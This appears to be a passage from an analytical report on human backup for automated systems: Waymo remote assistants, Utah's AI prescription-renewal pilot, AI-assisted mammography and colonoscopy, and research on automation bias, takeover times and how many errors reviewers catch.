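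The NTSB had not determined a cause in its preliminary account. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. He also noted that the agency's recommendations are not binding but could help other companies avoid the same mistake.

### Adviser or driver

Koopman argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he accepts that Waymo's agents do not steer or brake, but argues that they do part of the driving task when they supply a fact the car's next movement depends on. His example is an agent who tells a car the colour of a traffic light, which he says happened in a reported Waymo mishap. Waymo had told the Senate that an agent's guidance is just one more input to the software. Koopman replies that the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also just an input, since a computer decides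 how much power the wheels receive.

Waymo maintains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its agents only advise the software. It also told Markey that the certification organisation TÜV SÜD audited its remote assistance in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice, which distinguishes advice from remote driving. The audit is useful evidence about Waymo's procedures, but it can't settle the dispute over the definition, because an industry consortium wrote the best practice, and Interiano says that Aurora led the work on the definitions.

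The school bus case supports part of each argument. Waymo is right that its software controlled the car throughout, and the agent could not have pressed the brake. But deciding whether to wait for a school bus is part of driving, and the car moved off after the agent answered. If the agent had said "Yes", the car would presumably have waited. "Advice" is accurate about who controlled the car, but it understates how much the answer mattered.

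Koopman also suggests that a Waymo car could count as Level 2 for the few tens of seconds while it asks for help, before returning to Level 4. This fits the Austin case less well, because a Level 2 driver is already watching the road and can correct a mistake. Waymo's agents answer a question and move on to the next request, and they have no controls to stop a car that has started to pass a bus.

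His claim is also too broad if Waymo's cars really do resolve most requests before anyone answers, because no remote person contributes to those decisions. It is most convincing for requests where a remote person's answer determines what the car does. Markey asked how often human input changes a vehicle's plan. The answers would have shown how common such requests are, but this was one of the questions that all seven companies declined to answer.

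## Sending a clinical case to a clinician

A remote worker has seconds to respond when a self-driving car may be blocking a lane. A doctor who receives a case from software can often take a day to review it, order a blood test or ask the patient to come in. But the doctor will use that time only if something looks wrong or missing, and may see only what the software collected.

Clinics divide the work between software and clinicians in different ways. In a prescription pilot in Utah, software interviews the patient and proposes a decision, and a doctor signs it. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, software sorted mammograms so that radiologists could read most of them once instead of twice. In a group of Kenyan clinics, clinicians saw the patients and made the decisions, while software checked their notes for possible mistakes and warned them. The Kenyan clinicians had met their patients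 and could judge whether a warning made sense, whereas the Utah doctor has only the software's interview.

### Renewing a prescription in Utah

When an American prescription runs out of refills, a licensed prescriber has to renew it. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, accepts that this causes problems because some patients can't easily reach or afford a doctor, doctors handle emailed requests without pay, and many long-term prescriptions hardly change. Doctronic, a company with an AI health chatbot, proposed that its software do the renewals. Utah agreed in October 2025 not to enforce some of its licensing rules against the company for 12 months, and the service opened in January 2026.

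The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed, sets out the steps for renewing a prescription. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose, then checks Surescripts, a prescription-records network, for anything more recent. It asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and any blood tests that are due. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

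The original list had 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It left out controlled substances (drugs with a risk of abuse or addiction), injections and short courses of antibiotics. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

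The software must escalate a case to a doctor if the information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the patient may be having a complication. A case also goes to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send back any renewal that worries them. But if the software can't identify the patient or read the label at the start, the agreement requires it only to apologise and give an email address for technical support. This step does not send the patient to a doctor, although someone with a smudged label and two days of tablets left may need one more than most.

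The agreement reduces the doctors' role in phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the software sends renewals itself and a doctor reviews every one afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% each month. The state has since tightened the first phase by requiring 250 reviewed prescriptions for each group of drugs. Under the old rule, 250 uneventful renewals of cholesterol tablets could have ended advance review for blood thinners as well.

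Prescriptions carry a doctor's name in every phase, which could mislead a pharmacist because in the later phases the named doctor may have approved only the procedure the software follows. The agreement also protects that doctor from some disciplinary rules if they only lent their name and had no direct contact with the patient.

### What happened to 100 requests

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests. Doctors then judged both groups. The results for every 100 requests were roughly as follows.

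| Software's decision | First doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Renewal appropriate | 65 |
| Renew | More information needed | 7 |
| Escalate | Escalation appropriate | 19 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 9 |

The 7 requests in the second row matter most for safety, because in the third phase the patients would have received their drugs without a doctor reviewing the requests first. The 9 overcautious escalations took up doctors' time and delayed patients, but a doctor could still approve those requests.

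The state's data sheet also contains a higher figure of 97%. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. That is about 70 of the 72 recommended renewals. The first doctor accepted 65, and the second accepted another 4 or 5. Both doctors had doubts about the remaining 2.

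The 91% agreement rate from the first review is a fairer summary than the rate after the second, because the second doctor saw only cases the first had objected to. The second review could therefore raise the rate but never lower it. If the second doctor had also reviewed the 65 accepted cases and objected to 9% of them, as the first doctor did overall, both doctors would have approved only about 60 of the 72, or 83%.

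Some of that 9% is probably ordinary disagreement among doctors. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, the State of Utah reported that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. But the reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a recent fainting spell, two doctors could read the same incomplete interview and both approve the renewal.

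A similar Utah pilot, of Legion Health's software, has a stricter test. The software must escalate signs such as suicidal thoughts or mania, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires it to agree with doctors on more than 98% of its first 250 requests, then more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement makes how often the software agrees with doctors a benchmark but gives no number. If both pilots count agreement the same way, even the generous 97% would fall short of Legion's first threshold.

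The doctors who supplied Doctronic's results work with the company, which benefits if its software looks ready for the next phase. They weren't necessarily lenient, and they did object to some of the renewals. Doctronic also supplied the risk ratings for the disagreements. None of these ratings was worse than "minor-to-moderate risk" in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot.

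By August 2026 the state had begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) still relied on the five-month figures and reported that doctors approved every renewal. An independent reviewer could most usefully interview some of the patients again, or compare their full medical records with what they told the software, because checking the company's arithmetic would not reveal missing facts.

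Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. Loosening the criteria would turn some of the 9 overcautious escalations into renewals, but it could also let through some of the 19 requests that doctors thought the software was right to escalate. The published figures don't show how many. The state says it is in no hurry to reduce the overcaution.

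### The licensing board asks for a halt

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, in which the doctor considers the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the drug still works. It warned that without this assessment, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

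The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch. They mainly argued that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a doctor still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

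This answers the claim that patients were in immediate danger well, but it answers the board's main objection poorly, because the pilot aims to stop having a doctor approve every renewal. If each renewal needs a doctor's assessment, as the board believes, good results in the first phase can't justify the third. The state would have to show that the software's own questions are an adequate assessment, which requires knowing what happens to patients.

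The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a newer pilot by Nolla Health, which met the board before approval. Nolla's software can prescribe eight acne creams and gels to new patients. A doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews, which removes one weakness of the Doctronic figures. The drugs are also much safer, since the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

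### What the doctor doesn't receive

Two weeks after Utah refused to suspend the pilot, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describing what the software can miss. The memorandum compares a Surescripts record, which shows the drugs a pharmacy dispensed, with a patient's full medical record. The full record may also show that the patient's kidneys are getting worse, that a hospital stopped the drug last month, or that a patient on an antidepressant has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which can make the drug unsafe. The patient may not mention these things or know that they matter.

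The software also can't examine anyone. Drug Topics (2026) gives the example of lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure. Doctronic's software can't measure the patient's blood pressure before renewing the prescription, but a pharmacist can. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so a patient who feels well may report that the drug is working when it isn't.

Ordinary renewals can also be superficial. The memorandum points out that a busy practice may approve requests from a queue with little review, and that telehealth doctors often renew drugs for people whose records they have never seen. It also acknowledges that an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them, while the software has neither advantage. According to the memorandum, missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

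Despite this, the office decided not to require access to the full record. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and note the reason if they refuse. About 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, so a requirement might exclude the people the pilot is most meant to help. The office also argued that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record matters most.

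That last argument is hard to reconcile with the list. The memorandum mentions kidney tests for the diabetes drug metformin, liver tests for statins, and thyroid tests. The list includes metformin, five statins and the thyroid drug levothyroxine. The software asks whether patients have had the tests they need, but a patient who had a blood test may not know the result.

For some riskier drugs, the office proposed fixed rules for involving a doctor. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the software would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, painkillers such as ibuprofen and any planned operations, and would refer any "yes" to a doctor. The first renewal would last 30 days. The patient would have to see a doctor at about 90 days and then have a review twice a year, with current laboratory results on file. These rules are better than relying on the software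 to recognise an unusual case, because they bring in a doctor even when nothing seems wrong.

Mello notes that doctors also use expiring prescriptions to bring people in for preventive care. A woman who comes in about her blood pressure tablets might mention a lump in her breast, but software that asks only about the tablets would give her no reason to. The missed lump would not appear as an error in any of the pilot's agreement rates. In a letter to the state, the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) makes a broader version of the board's argument and rejects the idea that renewals are low-risk administrative work.

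### When software takes the history

Google tested a more ambitious version of this arrangement in 2025, in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. Its system, g-AMIE, interviewed patients by text but could not give them individual medical advice. It wrote a summary, a list of possible diagnoses, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A primary care doctor then read and edited these and decided whether to send the message.

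The researchers used 60 invented cases, with actors as the patients. They compared g-AMIE with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and with primary care doctors, all working under the same rule against giving advice. Independent assessors who did not know who had conducted each interview rated g-AMIE's interviews, summaries and proposed plans more highly than those of either human group, and the final decisions were better too. Supervising g-AMIE took doctors less time than a whole consultation had taken in Google's earlier work.

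The study shows that software can prepare a case well enough for a doctor to make a good decision without repeating the interview. But the comparison favoured g-AMIE, because clinicians don't normally interview patients by text and then withhold their opinion, and those in the study had not trained to do so. The patients were also actors with written cases, so they had the relevant facts ready when asked. Real patients may forget them, misunderstand the question or be too embarrassed to answer. Google has since worked with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients, which is a better test of whether the interview brings out the relevant facts.

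*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, shows how much information can be lost between an ordinary person and a chatbot. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain one of ten medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

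When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the chatbots, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. In their conversations with the chatbots, people left out important symptoms, and when a chatbot named the right condition, they often failed to pick it out from its other suggestions.

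These chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also imagining an illness, so they couldn't notice a symptom that the scenario left out. But the large gap between the chatbots alone and people using them is strong evidence that testing chatbots on complete written cases can't establish how well patients will do with them. Doctronic's fixed list of questions should prevent some of these omissions, but a patient who has forgotten a hospital visit may still answer "no" to a question about new illnesses.

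### Sorting mammograms

Software that sorts cases loses less information, because the radiologist still sees the original image. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in southern Sweden led by Kristina Lång of Lund University. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

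The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI-supported group and found more cancers.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Radiologists' readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

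Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. They matter here because they include the cancers that the readers missed. The researchers counted them over two years of follow-up and published the result in *The Lancet* in 2026. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 18% higher. This narrowly met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, but it did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

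Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, in which case finding them early could still help, or they might never have caused harm. About 23 of the extra 76 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some cancers of this kind never do. Longer follow-up could help distinguish these possibilities.

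MASAI is much stronger evidence than the Utah results, because it compared similar groups of women and followed them long enough for missed cancers to appear. But it tested only one AI product in one Swedish region, with fairly experienced radiologists. At least one radiologist read every image, so the trial also does not show that software can clear a mammogram by itself, as some programs do with normal chest X-rays.

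### Warning the clinician

At Penda Health's primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, the clinician takes the history and examines the patient, so the case doesn't have to go through software first. Penda built a tool called AI Consult with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads the clinician's notes at several points during the visit. A green signal means it has found no problem, yellow offers advice, and red requires the clinician to look at the warning before continuing. The clinician still decides what to do.

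Robert Korom of Penda and his colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, reported the results in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* in 2025. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians used the tool and others did not. Independent doctors then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

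These benefits are large for a system that takes no decisions away from anyone. But the raters judged written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the records more than the care. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a real benefit would be hard to detect this way. Penda planned a randomised trial with the health organisation PATH to measure patients' outcomes directly.

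Penda had to do more than install the tool to get the benefit. At first, clinicians finished more than a third of visits with a red warning unresolved. Penda then coached them, had some encourage their colleagues, and tracked how they responded, and the share fell to about a fifth. A clinic that bought the same software without doing this work might see a smaller improvement.

AI Consult also depends on the clinician's notes. If the clinician never asks about a recent miscarriage and so doesn't record it, the software can't find it in the notes, but it may prompt the clinician to ask. The advantage over Doctronic is that the patient is still in the room when the prompt appears, so the clinician can ask.

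### Cases that can wait and errors that stay hidden

A patient with three weeks of tablets left can wait for a doctor to consider an escalated renewal, but one who has just taken their last apixaban can't safely wait long, because stopping a blood thinner suddenly can lead to a stroke. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that pharmacists in the state may already dispense an emergency refill of a drug the patient is taking, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. This is somewhat like a car stopping at the kerb, since it keeps the patient's treatment unchanged while a person looks into the problem. However, if the drug itself is the problem, the refill keeps the patient on it.

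Medical errors are often harder to discover than driving errors. When floodwater swept a Waymo car into a creek in San Antonio, the company changed its operating limits the same day. But if software wrongly renews a drug that is damaging a patient's kidneys, there may be no visible sign for months. In Doctronic's third phase, doctors would review a monthly sample of only 5% to 10% of renewals, which would miss most errors of this kind.

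The early safety record in Utah is weak evidence because some harm could go unreported. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no report of a serious safety incident from Doctronic or the public. But a patient whose kidneys are slowly failing may feel well and have no reason to complain. A doctor who eventually finds the damage in a blood test may attribute it to age or diabetes, and may not know that software renewed the prescription.

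## Checking that the person catches the error

Engineers tend to automate the parts of a job they understand and leave people the rest. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this is a poor way to arrange human backup. The tasks left to operators of industrial plants were often the hardest, and automation had taken away the practice that would have prepared them.

An operator who has spent years watching a computer run a process may no longer be good at running it by hand. Yet taking over usually requires more skill than normal, because something has gone wrong. The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this. A remote worker who answers a stopped robotaxi has only seconds to learn what the car has been doing, as did the agent who gave the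 wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cited research from 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. She also saw a contradiction in asking operators to check a computer that their employer had installed because it made better decisions than they did.

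Her paper draws on earlier research rather than an experiment. She argued that a machine should shut itself down if stopping is simple and cheap, much as a robotaxi can pull over on a quiet street. Where stopping is harder, she suspected that the most reliable systems might need the most operator training, because their operators would get the least practice.

### Taking over a moving car

A driver who takes over from software has to look up, understand the scene, and get their hands and feet back to the controls. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long this takes when nothing is urgent. In a simulator at 70 miles an hour, 26 people were asked to either read a newspaper or monitor the system until it told them to take over. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) gives the range as 1.9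 to 25.7 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer.

The 25.7-second time is a good reason not to design for the average driver, but it doesn't measure how slowly people react to danger, because these drivers had no reason to hurry. Drivers with a newspaper were slower, and their times varied more.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, most of which gave drivers much less time. The average takeover took 2.72 seconds. Holding a device such as a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds, and drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first.

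That last result matters most for rare situations, because a real driver may go months before having to take over for the first time. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove under several conditions, so the published averages probably understate how long drivers would take on the road. Researchers also left out participants who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their averages can't establish how much warning is safe. Nearly all of the studies used simulators. A fast response may also be a bad one if the driver swerves or brakes too hard.

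A Level 4 car avoids this problem by stopping itself when it can't continue. But its developer will normally have tested it with a supervisor behind the wheel. The supervisor's task is even harder than that of the drivers in most of these experiments, because the supervisor may have to notice the danger without any signal from the car.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the supervisor's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also cites Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, and its lack of measures against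 complacency.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time it changed the classification, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay hard braking for one second, partly to prevent needless emergency stops and partly to let the supervisor take over.

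The supervisor had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash, looked up with about 1 second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

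The problem seems to have been wider than one employee's misconduct. The supervisor had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award. Uber had caught 18 other supervisors breaking its phone rules in the previous year, although it seldom checked the videos from its in-car cameras. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less well because it rarely fails. If that is right, improving the software alone would have made the supervisors less attentive.

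Uber had also made the supervisor's job harder about five months before the crash, when it stopped putting a second employee in the car to record unusual events and gave that task to the supervisor. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber brought back the second person and installed cameras that alert a supervisor who looks away for several seconds. The NTSB concluded only that these changes begin to address the problem. An eye-tracking camera can't establish whether a supervisor is thinking about the road.

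### Radiologists shown wrong suggestions

A radiologist checking software's reading of a mammogram has more time than a driver and doesn't need to look away from the image. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 27 radiologists, using a pretend AI system. For each of 50 mammograms, the radiologists saw the system's suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and then gave their own. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

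| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong score more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns probably overstates the effect of the AI's suggestions. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the radiologists did not also read the mammograms without AI, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have scored correctly without it. Some neighbouring BI-RADS scores lead to the same follow-up, so a wrong score would not always have harmed a patient.

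*Automation bias in action*, a Nottingham study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues published in July 2026, did include unaided readings. Ten people who read mammograms for the NHS, with a median of 14 years' experience, read a set of mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product, while cameras tracked their eyes. The final analysis used 60 cases. In the 14 cases where the software missed a cancer, the median reader found 71% of the cancers alone but only 39% with the software, a fall from about ten cancers to five or six, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

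The readers did better with the software on its false alarms, of which there were also 14. The median share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%, possibly because the software shows a score beside each mark, and a low score may reassure a reader who was already suspicious of that area. A reader can also examine a false mark and dismiss it, but the software doesn't mark the cancers it misses.

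Another explanation is that the readers had become less willing to recall women by the second round, which would produce both changes. Every reader did the unaided round first, so the study can't completely rule this out. Eye-tracking gives some support to the automation-bias explanation, because readers looked less at the cancers the software had missed. But the change was small, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second, and probably can't account for such a large fall by itself. Ten readers and 14 missed cancers are also too few for a precise estimate.

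Other experiments have found similar results. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes a study from Milan in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group averaged 85% and the second 73%, although all the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both received sound advice, the errors lowered the second group's score on the other three by about 23 percentage points.

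Radiologists can still do better overall with AI. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes a study in which AI made radiologists more accurate and drew more of their attention to suspicious areas. The Swedish MASAI trial also found more cancers with AI support. Suppose the software misses 100 of 1,000 cancers. If its marks raise the radiologists' detection of the other 900 from 85% to 90%, they find 45 more. If they find 39 of the missed 100 instead of 71, they find 32 fewer. The screening programme still finds 13 more cancers overall, but its radiologists have become a much weaker safeguard against the software's misses.

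### Colonoscopy without the software

Automation bias affects decisions while the software is giving advice, but deskilling, the loss of ability through lack of practice, would also affect people when the software is off. The best-known clinical evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

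Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

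The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned to search the bowel properly. The later group of patients included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, since men have more adenomas. The group was also slightly younger, which should have lowered the rate. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

The study still can't show that the software caused the fall. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed at the four centres that winter could have caused it. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 compared with 0.062), so the extra missed growths, if there were any, were probably the less dangerous ones. Three months seems a short time for someone with decades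 of experience to lose a skill, so the doctors may have kept the skill but got used to waiting for the software's marks.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published reply with the same title, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors who trust the software to find growths may spend their attention on other things, such as exposing all of the bowel wall. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is off or wrong. That is a reasonable distinction, but it offers little comfort to a patient whose doctor is working without the software that day.

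In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described the study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for proper trials. They added that existing trials comparing AI days with non-AI days at the same clinic may overstate the software's benefit if doctors have got worse on the non-AI days. Earlier randomised trials found that the software raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points on average, and some of that gain could be due to doctors doing worse without it.

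Scimex points out that the results may not apply to less experienced doctors. Bainbridge had a related worry about automated plants. Their first supervisors had learned to run them by hand, and she thought later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. Hospitals that now train doctors alongside AI could face this problem when today's specialists retire.

### Whether people are better at unusual cases

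Human backup is based on the assumption that people handle rare cases better than the software does. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested a broader version of this assumption in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pools 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

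Two of the experiments illustrate the difference. In one, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In the other, the AI was 73% accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews and people were 55% accurate, but together they reached only 69%. The people who were good at recognising birds could apparently tell when to trust the AI, while those judging hotel reviews overruled it too often when it was right. Few of the 106 experiments resemble work at a hospital or a robotaxi company, but the pattern matches Bainbridge's complaint about asking people to check a machine that does the job better than they do.

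Language models now do very well on some rare diagnoses. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an exercise in which the doctor or the software had to ask questions and order tests. Microsoft's system reached the right diagnosis in up to 85.5% of cases, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20%.

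The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because they could not look anything up or ask a colleague. A general practitioner would normally refer such a patient to a specialist. The journal also chooses instructive cases with known answers, and somebody has already recorded the relevant findings. Many real patients have nothing seriously wrong, and a system that looks for rare diseases in every patient could order many needless tests.

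Even a fairer test would leave out the cases that matter most for backup. The journal's editors choose cases that are difficult for doctors, but a reviewer has to catch the cases that the software gets wrong, which may be ordinary to a person. In the Nottingham study, readers working alone found most of the 14 cancers that the software missed. A person can therefore be a useful backup to software that is better on average, as long as the two make different mistakes. A doctor who can examine the patient may also have information that the software lacks.

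### How many errors get past both

Suppose two clinics use the same software and have equally qualified reviewers. At each clinic, the software handles 10,000 cases and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 100 errors. If the reviewer at one clinic catches 90% of the errors, 10 remain, or 0.1% of all cases. If the reviewer at the other catches 40%, close to the Nottingham figure for missed cancers, 60 remain, or 0.6%, which is six times as many.

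A doctor who gets 90% of cases right will usually catch fewer than 90% of the software's errors, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 cancers are obvious and 200 are faint. The software misses 2% of the obvious ones and 42% of the faint ones, or 100 in total (16 plus 84). A radiologist working separately has the same miss rates. If their errors were independent across all 1,000 cancers, about 10 cancers would be missed by both. Instead, both miss about 35 of the faint cancers (42% of 42% of 200) and hardly any of the obvious ones, so the radiologist catches only about 64 of the software's 100 misses, even without automation bias.

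Shared information makes this worse. In Utah's prescription pilot, for example, a fact missing from the software's interview can mislead the reviewing doctor too.

People may also catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves, because its errors become rarer. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher who studies visual search, on the finding that people miss more of what they are looking for when it becomes rarer. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a screening clinic, where cancers are rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, but 12% when they read the same mammograms in a session where half of the images showed cancer.

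Errors by good software are rare too. If an update cuts the software's error rate from 1% to 0.1%, but the reviewer's catch rate falls from 90% to 40% because there are so few errors to find, the rate of errors that reach patients falls from 0.1% to 0.06%. That is a 40% reduction, even though the software makes a tenth as many errors as before.

### Remedies and how well they work

One remedy is to make the person decide before seeing the software's answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of animals. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. An independent first reading therefore protects against bad advice but also leads people to reject some good advice. It also takes as long as a reading without AI, so a hospital that bought the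 software to save time would lose most of that benefit.

A hospital or company can measure how many errors a reviewer catches by adding test cases with known answers to the normal work. These cases may also keep reviewers alert. In experiments with simulated luggage X-rays, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with many weapons and immediate feedback helped people miss fewer weapons when they became rare again. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often, since operators would stop trusting it. Reviewers who know that some cases are tests, and learn afterwards which ones, should have less reason to blame the software.

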